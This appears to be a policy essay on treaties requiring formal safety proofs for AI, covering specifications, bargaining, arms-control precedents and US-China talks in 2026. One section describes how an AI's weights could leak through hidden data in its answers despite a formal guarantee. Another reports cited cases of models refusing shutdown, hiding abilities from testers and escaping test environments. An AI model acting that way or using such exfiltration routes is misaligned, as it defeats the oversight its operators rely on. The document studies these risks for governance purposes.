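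Proving that a system meets a specification works badly for weapons, because the specification is the secret. If A proves that its drones never strike within 500 metres of a hospital, B learns that it can protect its missile launchers by placing them near hospitals. A vaguer rule would reveal less, but it would also be a weaker guarantee. A might agree to publish limits it already follows openly under the laws of war, but it is unlikely to publish limits its commanders need to keep secret from an enemy.

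For civilian systems, the parties could show the specification and world model only to inspectors bound by rules like the Convention's confidentiality annex. That protects an operator's secrets from competitors but excludes everyone else affected. People who live beside the chemical plant could not take part in the public deliberation that Dalrymple and colleagues want, because only a few foreign inspectors would have read the limit. A could at least publish the specification itself and keep details of the plant in the restricted part of the file.

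## Agreeing on a specification that rival states would accept

If A publishes its specification, B can read what A has promised. But the two governments must first agree on what a specification should require, and no proof can settle that. For example, a specification for a grid controller could require it to cut off either factories or homes first when power is short. Engineers could prove that a controller obeys either rule, but somebody still has to decide whose losses matter more.

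Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities for AI safety, distinguishes specification, which defines a system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. Scientists in rival countries can share the verification work fairly easily, but their governments must approve the specification.

### From shared catastrophes to political content

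Rival governments should find it easiest to agree to prevent harms that would hurt them both. The United States and China both belong to the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons, and neither wants a chatbot to help terrorists make them. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a Chinese framework from that year whose drafters warned that extremists could learn about such weapons from AI and proposed keeping the most sensitive data out of training. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, a later white paper appears to be the first document from China's central government to highlight the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals.

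The United States and China have already agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which their presidents affirmed in November 2024 (Future of Life Institute, *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain*, 2025).

Both countries also worry about losing control of AI, but "loss of control" has no settled meaning. Two governments could sign a ban on it and find out years later that one meant a chatbot ignoring an instruction and the other meant the end of human rule. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) calls it one of the most discussed risks of frontier AI and one of the hardest to analyse concretely. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reviewed definitions from several fields and proposed three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

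Attacks on infrastructure are more contested, because governments carry out cyberattacks themselves. Each government would like to stop criminals and runaway AI agents from attacking its power stations, but might not want to give up its own ability to attack a rival's. They could agree that no AI system should attack anything without a human order, but that rule would leave each state exposed to any attack that a rival's officials ordered.

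Political content is the hardest subject to agree on. According to Sheehan and Singer, China has written its binding AI rules so far mainly to control politically sensitive content. An American government could hardly accept a specification that forbids chatbots to criticise a ruling party. States could leave such rules to national law, where each already has its own.

### Where published red lines overlap

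Scientists, campaigners, Chinese officials and AI companies have all published lists of what AI should not do. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists named five red lines. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive the people who design and regulate them. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that participants in the fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

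The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people, including scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed it when it appeared in September 2025, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none, and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

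China's official list is longer. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, includes the principle that AI must always remain under human control. It cites industry reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment to attack real systems. It also counts export controls by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, lists other items that American documents lack, such as threats to ideological security and a right not to be forced to take sides.

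Developers mostly publish thresholds instead of prohibitions, promising stronger safeguards once a model's dangerous abilities pass a certain level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such policies, none of them Chinese.

| Subject | Scientists and campaigners | Chinese government documents | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | No AI that helps to develop them | Keep sensitive data out of training | Stronger safeguards above a threshold |
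| Loss of control | No self-copying without human permission, and always a way to switch the system off | AI always under human control, with emergency shut-offs | Some thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research |
| Cyberattacks | No uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | Warnings about agents that attack without being told to | Stronger safeguards above a threshold |
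| Nuclear command | No handing of launch decisions to AI | Human control, affirmed jointly with the United States | Outside company policies |

The lists overlap, but they are not independent. The four scientists who started the Dialogues, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, all signed the Global Call. The campaign reports that the same six areas of risk came up at each of its workshops. It names Britain, Brazil, India and Japan among the governments that took part, but not the United States or China.

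China's framework is also not compulsory, but regulators can use it as a yardstick for companies, according to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, told CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. A proof requirement might need to cover only what they agree on, since a specification can omit whatever the parties would rather not discuss.

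The lists also mix conditional rules with absolute ones. OpenAI's policy for models with a critical level of cyberattack ability is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A proof requirement is also conditional, because it lets a system run once somebody has shown that it is safe. "No handing of launch decisions to AI" is absolute, because it sets no condition that a developer could meet.

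### From a red line to a checkable statement

One of the Global Call's examples would prohibit AI systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. Chinese and Western scientists have both endorsed a version of it, and its subject is closer to ordinary computing than most red lines are. To turn it into a specification, a drafter has to replace each phrase with something a proof can handle:

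1. "Can" becomes "ever does". Nobody knows how to prove what a neural network could do in every possible setting, so the statement covers the system only as its operator has installed it. The same model on a thief's computer falls outside it.
2. "Replicate" becomes "write the weights file, w, to a machine outside an approved list, S". The specification no longer covers a system that trains a smaller model to imitate it.
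3. "Explicit human authorisation" becomes "a valid digital signature from a key on a list, H". The signature doesn't show that its owner understood the request, or that the owner was the one who signed.
4. "Significantly improve" becomes "run with weights that have a new fingerprint". This covers too much, because a harmless repair now needs a signature. It also covers too little, because a system could improve its results by keeping better notes, or by advising the engineers who train its successor.

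The first half of the specification then reads:

for every time t and every machine m outside S, if the system writes w to m at time t, then a key in H signed a permission naming w and m before t.

Engineers could plausibly prove this, because ordinary software controls the disks and network connections. The world model would have to list every way data can leave.

The answers are one such route. Suppose a model's weights take up 80 gigabytes and the service sends 10 million answers a day of about 2 kilobytes each, or 20 gigabytes a day in total. In the worst case, every byte would carry a hidden piece of the weights, and the whole model could be leaked in four days. The specification would still hold, because no single answer would contain the file. The parties could limit outgoing text to 1 gigabyte a day, which would stretch the four days to 80 but cut the service to 500,000 answers a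 day. To choose a limit, they would have to weigh A's revenue against B's fears.

The formal version also reveals that the specification restrains A's AI but not A. The keys in H belong to A's own officials, who could authorise ten thousand copies in an afternoon. That might be enough for B if B fears only a runaway system. If B also fears what A would do with ten thousand obedient copies, it needs a limit on the number of copies, which A has much less reason to accept.

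### The bargaining solver and its critics

States that want different specifications need a way to choose. The scheme davidad outlined in 2022 uses a "bargaining solver", software that calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each plan the AI has found. It then picks a Pareto-optimal plan, meaning that no other plan would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. Many plans usually pass this test, so the solver also needs a rule for choosing among them.

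The mathematician John Nash published the best-known rule in 1950. For each option, the parties work out how much each of them would gain compared with its fallback, which is what it would get if the talks failed. They then multiply the gains together and choose the option with the largest product.

Suppose A and B are considering three draft specifications. The compromise is worth 4 to each. A's draft is worth 7 to A and 1 to B, and B's draft is worth 2 to A and 6 to B.

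| Draft | Worth to A, B | Product if both fallbacks are 0 | Product if B's fallback is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 4, 4 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| A's draft | 7, 1 | 7 × 1 = 7 | None, because B does better without a deal |
| B's draft | 2, 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

If both sides would get nothing without a deal, the compromise wins. If B's fallback rises to 3, perhaps because it has built a strong AI industry, B's draft wins, even though the drafts are unchanged. A state can therefore improve its terms by becoming better able to do without the treaty.

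Multiplying the values has an advantage over adding them. Each draft's values add up to 8, so adding them produces a tie. If B doubled all its numbers, the totals would become 12, 9 and 14, and B's draft would win only because B had changed its unit of measurement. The products would all double, so the compromise would still come first.

Nash's rule still depends on states reporting their numbers honestly. If B's real fallback is 0 but B persuades the solver that it is 3, B gets a draft it values at 6 instead of 4. Unlike a chip count, a government's claim about how much it would mind having no treaty can't be checked by inspection.

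Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, object that the scheme replaces a technical solution with a political bargain. They ask who the stakeholders would be, suggesting countries, religions, companies and future generations as candidates. They also ask who would represent each stakeholder, how much weight each would get and how anyone would measure its gains and losses. Segerie later became one of the lead organisers of the Global Call, which is trying to get governments to do this bargaining through ordinary diplomacy.

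In the example, whoever chooses the participating states and their weights can get any of the three drafts chosen. With fallbacks of 0 and equal weights for A and B, the compromise wins. Suppose a third state, C, joins, and the compromise is worth 1 to it, A's draft 5 and B's draft 1. The products become 16, 35 and 12, and A's draft wins. If C is left out and B gets twice A's weight, perhaps because it has more people, B's gains are squared. The products become 64, 7 and 72, and B's draft wins.

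Davidad defends the scheme as an attempt to rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, not to capture everything people value. Kolly and Segerie mention the hope that most stakeholders would put human survival first, but they are uncertain how robust the approach is. If most did, each party would value all reasonable drafts against a shared catastrophe about equally, and the choice of rule would matter little. States would value drafts of content rules very differently. The solver might help negotiators find drafts they had overlooked, but a state that disliked its answer could refuse it.

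### Disputes over the world model

Two states can agree on a specification but disagree about the facts the proof relies on. Suppose state A runs a chlorine plant two kilometres from its border with state B, and the specification forbids any leak that could harm people in B. A's scientists calculate that the largest leak the plant's controller allows would be dangerous up to one kilometre away. B's scientists use a different wind model and calculate that it would be dangerous up to three kilometres away, far enough to reach B.

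A and B don't have to agree on which wind model is right. Kolly and Segerie expect the world model to be a collection of models, because many sciences have competing theories, and the proof would have to hold in the worst case among those models. A's controller would then have to be safe under both A's and B's wind models, perhaps by keeping less chlorine in each tank.

The drawback is that adding a model to the collection can only make it harder for a system to pass. If each party may add models freely, B can close A's plant by submitting an unrealistically pessimistic wind model, and A can do the same to B. The treaty would need a test for admitting models. It could require each party to publish predictions from its model, and the Technical Body would remove any model that measurements contradicted.

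Arms control has had a similar dispute. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and each side estimated the other's explosions from seismic waves. The Reagan administration concluded that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Many seismologists replied that the American formula suited the rock in Nevada, and that the rock under the main Soviet test site transmitted the waves better. If seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for every tenfold increase in yield, a 150-kiloton test at a site that adds 0.3 to the magnitude would be estimated at about 380 kilotons.

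In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site with instruments close to the blast. They then agreed on new checking procedures, and the treaty came into force in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed. A and B could likewise release a harmless gas at the border and measure how far it spreads.

Experiments work less well for the most important questions about AI. Researchers cannot stage losses of control to measure how often they would happen, and people's reactions to persuasive AI may change from year to year. A cautious collection of models would then have to include some very pessimistic ones, and few proofs about general-purpose systems would hold under them.

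### Loopholes and the general purpose criterion

Davidad's optimistic example of a simple specification is keeping the volume of music below 80 decibels, which protects people's hearing without any need to understand the music. This works because the harm depends on one measurable quantity. Kolly and Segerie note that he expects such rules to keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution exists, and they worry about relying on them for decades.

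Most harms can be caused in more than one way, and a literal rule encourages people to look for a way it doesn't cover. If a specification forbids a design program to output any molecule on a list of nerve agents, a chemist can ask for a nerve agent that is not on the list.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, an approach known as the general purpose criterion. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal for treating water but banned in an artillery shell. The Convention's three schedules list chemicals for declaration and inspection, but they do not define what is banned.

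In 2018 somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The poisoning was still a forbidden use of a chemical weapon, because the criterion covers any toxic chemical used to poison people.

A proof checker cannot apply a criterion like this one, because a program's code does not show what its owner intends. But a treaty can combine a formal specification, which would play the same role as the schedules and be checked by machines every day, with a sentence in ordinary language that covers whatever the specification misses. An extra paragraph in the illustrative clause might read: "No Party uses an AI system to cause mass casualties, or knowingly lets one do so, whether or not the system has a valid certificate." Under this paragraph, A could not defend a massacre by showing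 that its proof was correct.

However, people have to interpret the sentence, and A and B may disagree about what A knew. The parties should also state which text prevails if the texts conflict. The Chemical Weapons Convention has six equally authentic language versions, including Chinese, English and Russian. A formal specification would have only one version, but diplomats would still argue over whether its symbol for "harm" matched the word in their own language.

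### Changing the specification

The Convention's parties can change its schedules without amending its main articles. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General, and the Executive Council has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting it. If the Council recommends acceptance and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days later. If a state objects, the full Conference of the parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. Amending the main articles is much harder, because a single negative vote blocks the change.

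The parties added Novichok agents to the schedules this way. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal in October 2018, and Russia later submitted its own. The Conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the poisoning.

Even with no objection, the time limits add up to 360 days. Chemistry changes slowly enough for that delay to be acceptable. But if the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, a new computing threshold would be about three times too high on the day it took effect. Developers can change their own commitments faster because they don't need anyone else's agreement, but this also makes the commitments easier to weaken. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), some companies have weakened their commitments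 over time without a clear justification, and outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a log of changes.

With a formal specification, unlike a chemical list, a party that wants stricter wording can submit a proof that every system satisfying the new text also satisfies the old one. Each government can check the proof with its own software in seconds, so the parties need not argue about whether the change secretly loosens the rules. The treaty could allow such changes on a short deadline and require consensus for all others.

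A state can use even a stricter rule against its rival. B might propose a lower pressure limit that its own new reactors meet easily and A's older ones cannot. A would need the right to object, and its operators would need time to adapt, so the short deadline could apply only to changes that every certified system would already meet.

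## Why states might refuse a proof requirement

A government that expects a rival to use the rules against it may decide not to sign the treaty at all. Its reasoning might run like this:

1. Few states can write the specifications and proofs, or make hardware that others would trust.
2. A rule that demands these things therefore gives those few states a say over everyone's AI.
3. They will use that say to keep their rivals behind.
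4. So other states should not sign.

No one has yet proposed a proof requirement to governments, but governments have used each step of this argument in disputes over nuclear energy, biological weapons and AI chips.

### Where the expertise is

The main proof languages come from a few rich countries. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in the United States in 2013. Coq, now called Rocq, comes from the French research institute Inria, and Isabelle comes from universities in Cambridge and Munich. The team that verified seL4 worked in Sydney. An American-led team develops α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the yearly neural-network verification competition from 2021 to 2025.

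All of these are free to download, though, and a state can use a proof language it did not invent. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes proofs in Lean. It solved 88.9% of a standard set of 244 problems, many from school mathematics competitions. A ministry with three proof engineers could now get help that was not available a few years earlier.

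The illustrative clause would take much of that help away. DeepSeek built the full-sized prover on the same base model as DeepSeek-R1, whose training exceeded the clause's threshold, so the ministry could run the prover only at a declared research site with no outside connection. A drafter who wanted to spread expertise would exempt AI that only writes proofs, since a proof checker will catch its mistakes.

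Writing a good world model takes knowledge of the system being modelled. Indian engineers know how the Indian grid behaves in a heatwave better than foreign engineers do. They may need help expressing that knowledge in a formal language, but training people to do so takes a few years, whereas building a chip industry can take decades.

Concentration is greatest in hardware. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres with specialised AI chips. Epoch AI estimated that year that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Its data covered only 10–20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. American companies design most of the leading chips, and Huawei is the main Chinese competitor. According to The Straits Times, Bessent claims that China is "probably many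 years behind" in chips, though he has an interest in saying so.

Government testing capacity is also unevenly spread. The international network of AI safety institutes had ten members when it began in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya was the only African member, and Latin America had none. China and India were outside the network and set up their own bodies in early 2025.

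The claim that few states have the expertise is true of chips, partly true of testing and writing specifications, and mostly false of checking a finished proof. How much it counts against a treaty depends on what the treaty requires. A clause about industrial controllers requires chemists, grid engineers and a 300-line proof checker, while a clause that relies on attestation from advanced chips depends on Nvidia or Huawei.

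### From expertise to influence

A state that can write proofs may still have little say in which proofs are accepted. The parties could give every member a vote on specifications, and the proof checker returns the same result in every country, but the people who review the premises would still have influence. Suppose that 80% of qualified reviewers come from three countries and that the Technical Body draws panels of three reviewers at random. The chance that at least two members of a panel come from those countries is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³, or about 90%. A rule that each panel must include two reviewers from elsewhere would prevent such a majority, but the remaining 20% of reviewers would then have to fill two-thirds of the seats, so reviews would be slow until more people had trained.

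The reviewing states could also gain influence before any vote by writing the first draft. If American engineers have already formalised the behaviour of a power grid, other governments will probably start from their text. Small choices in it, such as how long a blackout may last before it counts as harm, could survive for years because those governments lack the staff to question them.

However, states without expertise are already subject to foreign influence. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres in other countries. The governments of those countries had no vote on the American rule. Even a weak vote under a treaty would give a small state more say over such rules than it has now.

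### A treaty with two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave its members unequal obligations. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. Every other member had to give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. The five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty set no deadline.

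India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it judged that the treaty lacked an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India had argued for such a balance, and the UN General Assembly had adopted it as a principle in 1965. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and its officials later described the arrangement as "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan and Israel did not sign either.

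India's conduct over chemical weapons suggests that it did not object to inspection as such. In 1993 it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same rule for every member. It declared a stockpile four years later and finished destroying it in 2009, with OPCW inspectors checking the work. The difference between the treaties cannot fully explain why India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, because India also had security reasons to want a nuclear option, with China next door.

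A proof requirement that applied to every state would resemble the chemical treaty on paper, but negotiators could easily turn it into something closer to the nuclear one, most likely by exempting existing models. If the treaty exempted every model trained before a certain date, that date would work like the nuclear treaty's cutoff of 1 January 1967. American and Chinese companies, which trained most of the models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, could keep selling those models, while a Brazilian or Indian company that entered the market a year later would need a proof that nobody knows how to produce.

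An exemption for existing models would be less objectionable if it expired. If those models had to obtain a certificate or shut down within three years, latecomers would at least know when the advantage ended. They would also remember the nuclear powers' 1968 promise to pursue disarmament, and would probably want the expiry date in the treaty itself, so that no single state could postpone it.

Unequal treaties can still attract members. More than 180 states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many of which had no prospect of building a bomb and did not want their neighbours to build one. But the few that stayed out included those most able to build one. Similarly, a hundred states without leading laboratories could join an AI treaty while a state that has them stays out.

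### Whether the rule would keep rivals behind

Suppose state A's best systems are eight months ahead of state B's, and the treaty requires a proof for each new system. If a proof takes both states six months, the lead stays at eight months. But if A's better AI for writing proofs lets it finish in three months while B needs nine, A's lead in usable systems grows to fourteen months, even though A has only followed the treaty.

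Chinese officials and newspapers already suspect the United States of wanting such a result. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development and continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook for AI. The Commerce Ministry, answering a separate American accusation that Chinese firms copy American models, said the United States was seeking a monopoly.

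Guo did not reject safety rules and said all parties should work together on AI. China's own frameworks call for human control and emergency shut-offs. But according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Beijing has opposed measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. In the Los Angeles Times article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

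Statements by American officials could reasonably lead a Chinese negotiator to doubt that the United States would support a rule that let China catch up. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

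A treaty could address the lead by setting the same waiting period for everyone, so that a state gained nothing from having faster proof-writing AI. It could also require parties to share proof tools, which would reduce the difference between three months and nine. Neither term would change the American export controls, which exist independently of any AI treaty. China would probably want to discuss those controls, and some of the offers that might change a refusal would be part of those talks.

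### Backdoors in chips

China has already had a public dispute over the kind of hardware a proof requirement might use. In April 2025 Washington stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls in Congress for advanced chips to carry tracking features, and claims by American AI experts that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

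Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. Members of Congress had called for location tracking in chips, though. A bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced that May would have required exporters to ensure that advanced chips could report their location, so that Washington could detect smuggling.

If chips enforced a proof requirement, Nvidia could no longer deny that its chips have kill switches. A chip that refuses to run uncertified software has a built-in kill switch, and one that stops when its licence expires can be shut down remotely. A treaty could put the switch under joint control, but Chinese engineers would still have to make sure that the American manufacturer had not kept a second one. Location checks are even closer to what the Cyberspace Administration complained about, because inspectors would use the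 same feature to find undeclared chips.

The two countries may swap positions in this dispute as China relies less on American hardware. Chinese buyers ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they could get under licence in November 2026, and Bessent attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips. If those efforts succeed, American inspectors would have to rely on attestation from Huawei chips, which Congress is unlikely to trust more than the Cyberspace Administration trusts American ones. Reuters' *US lawmakers seek to undercut Chinese AI and tech sales abroad* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill to subsidise allied purchases of American technology. The bill includes a warning against depending on rivals "whose governments may compel access to data, networks, or systems".

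Fear of backdoors is a strong objection to chip-based enforcement but a weaker one to a proof requirement itself. Network taps, re-running and inspections do not depend on the rival's chips. A treaty using these methods would be slower and more expensive to run, but it would remove the complaint Beijing has already made.

### When the strongest state refuses

Strong states can refuse verification that weaker states would accept, contrary to what the argument from unequal expertise predicts. This happened in 2001 with a proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectorate, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol that would add one. It would have required declarations from certain laboratories and factories, visits to them, and investigations of suspected breaches.

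In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept the draft, even with changes. He argued that it would not improve the ability to detect cheating, because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons, and that it would put security work and confidential business information at risk. The United States had the world's largest biotechnology industry and a large biodefence programme. Six weeks later, The New York Times revealed secret American projects, including the building of a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Washington described the projects as defensive, but declarations and visits might have forced the United States to explain them to other governments.

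The American decision to reject the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention ended the negotiation, and the Convention had no inspectorate for more than two decades afterwards. The draft also had critics who thought it did too little for less technologically advanced countries, because several developing countries had wanted it to weaken the export controls that richer states keep on biological equipment.

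Both of Mahley's objections also apply to AI. The one about business secrets is easier to meet for software, because vaccine factories had no equivalent of a zero-knowledge proof. The one about cheating is harder to meet, because a single chip can run an uncertified model and is easier to hide than a working fermenter. A government could object that the requirement would bind its own law-abiding companies but miss a rival's secret programme.

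The leader's risk depends on how long a proof takes. If A has an eight-month lead and B secretly skips the proofs, a six-month proof would leave A two months ahead, while a ten-month proof would put it two months behind. A leader can therefore tolerate undetected cheating only while proofs take less time than its lead. Nobody can yet produce a proof for a general-purpose chatbot, so for those systems an American government would be asked to give up its advantage indefinitely and trust B to hold back too.

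A War on the Rocks article gives further reasons for great powers to resist limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and according to the article, there is little appetite for new arms control among three nuclear rivals. The article also says governments are reluctant to accept constraints because AI's future military value is uncertain. That uncertainty could also favour an agreement, since a government that might be behind in ten years has some reason to want rules that protect the loser, though Trump and Bessent do not speak as if they were uncertain.

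### Military exemptions

Governments could make a proof requirement easier to accept by exempting their armed forces, as existing AI rules do. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover national defence.

An exemption this broad would remove much of the reason for a treaty between rivals. Both armies are trying to make decisions faster. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*) that China's armed forces want AI to help them act before their adversaries do, and Frudd reports that the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. If B signed a treaty that covered A's chemical plants but not A's drones, B would disclose a good deal about its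 own plants without reducing the danger it feared most. A government could also call almost any system military, since armies run hospitals, warehouses and payrolls.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine and protection against attack. An AI treaty could likewise exempt a fixed number of chips from the proof requirement, and inspectors could count them without seeing what they were used for.

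Any exemption for secret chips would have to be small. If state A had 1.1 million declared chips and could use 2% of them, or 22,000, in secret, those chips could repeat the training of gpt-oss-120B in under three days. A limit of 100 chips would stretch this to about a year and a half. But 100 chips could still run 100 copies of a finished model, and the armed forces would probably not accept so few. An exemption large enough for them would probably be too large for their rivals.

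The parties could instead require something weaker than proof for military systems. The United States and China have taken a small step of this kind by reaching an understanding that a human should be involved before any major military operation. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much a person must do. As the understanding stands, a commander who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute might comply with it.

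### Positions in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but neither has accepted a limit that the other could check. Their presidents discussed an official dialogue in Beijing in May and announced it after Xi's visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, and both mention the incident channel, but the American one calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

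The channel would need only officials who answer the telephone, though The Straits Times reports that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks the new channel can work without strategic trust, because it requires only that both sides admit to shared vulnerabilities. Under a proof requirement, each side would also have to accept limits and let the other check that it keeps to them.

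Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the part of the talks closest to a proof requirement. To compare tests, engineers have to state what a model should not do, and they could then write some of those limits as formal specifications. But the exchange would not oblige either country to adopt the other's practices.

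Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any such regulation and won't allow anything that would "control and stifle" the technology. But after the summit, according to Frudd, he said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that he was open to reasonable rules unless they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. The illustrative clause would fail that test because it would shut down the leading chatbots. A clause limited to power grids and chemical plants might pass, if Trump did not regard the inspectorate as globalist.

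Xi has spoken more favourably of rules. In the summer he called for laws, monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state news agency account of Xi telling Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks together. Xi did not mention foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres in these statements.

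Some members of Congress want more than the White House. IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* describes a bill by Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley that would direct the State Department to negotiate safeguards with China, including model testing, independent audits and verification of compliance. The talks would focus on loss of control, major cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The bill would also authorise $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to develop common standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on frontier AI.

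As IANS describes it, the Liccardo–Kiley bill does not mention formal proof, but one of its restrictions would suit it. Participants in the talks could not share proprietary technology, sensitive security information or anything that would help a rival copy a model. American experts therefore could not show Chinese colleagues a company's weights, or test results that revealed how the company trained its model. They could share an open-source proof checker and a draft specification, since neither belongs to a company. This restriction would become an obstacle later, when a Chinese reviewer asked to see the world model of an American power grid.

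Other governments have some choice between the two powers. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in Hong Kong's *The Standard*, counts 26 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and 37 members of the World AI Cooperation Organization that China launched in July. Kazakhstan belongs to both. Each grouping could adopt its own specifications, and a country that sold machinery to both would need two proofs for each controller. That would be expensive, though a single proof would do if one specification were stricter than the other. Governments like Canada's would benefit most from a single set of rules but have the least power to produce one. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the Shenzhen meeting that the lack of global governance was an "enormous risk".

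### Who would gain most

The states with the best AI would not necessarily gain the most from a proof requirement. Under the illustrative clause:

| State | Likely gains | Likely losses |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A check on Chinese AI, and more work for its proof engineers and chip designers | Its leading chatbots, until someone can prove them safe |
| China | A check on American AI, and a vote on the rules | Its open-weight models, with which it has sought influence abroad |
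| Germany, France and Japan | Sales by established makers of industrial controllers, such as Siemens, Schneider Electric and Yokogawa | Foreign chatbots that their companies use |
| States with few AI companies | Protection from other countries' accidents, and a vote | Free models, and the cost of certifying listed plants |

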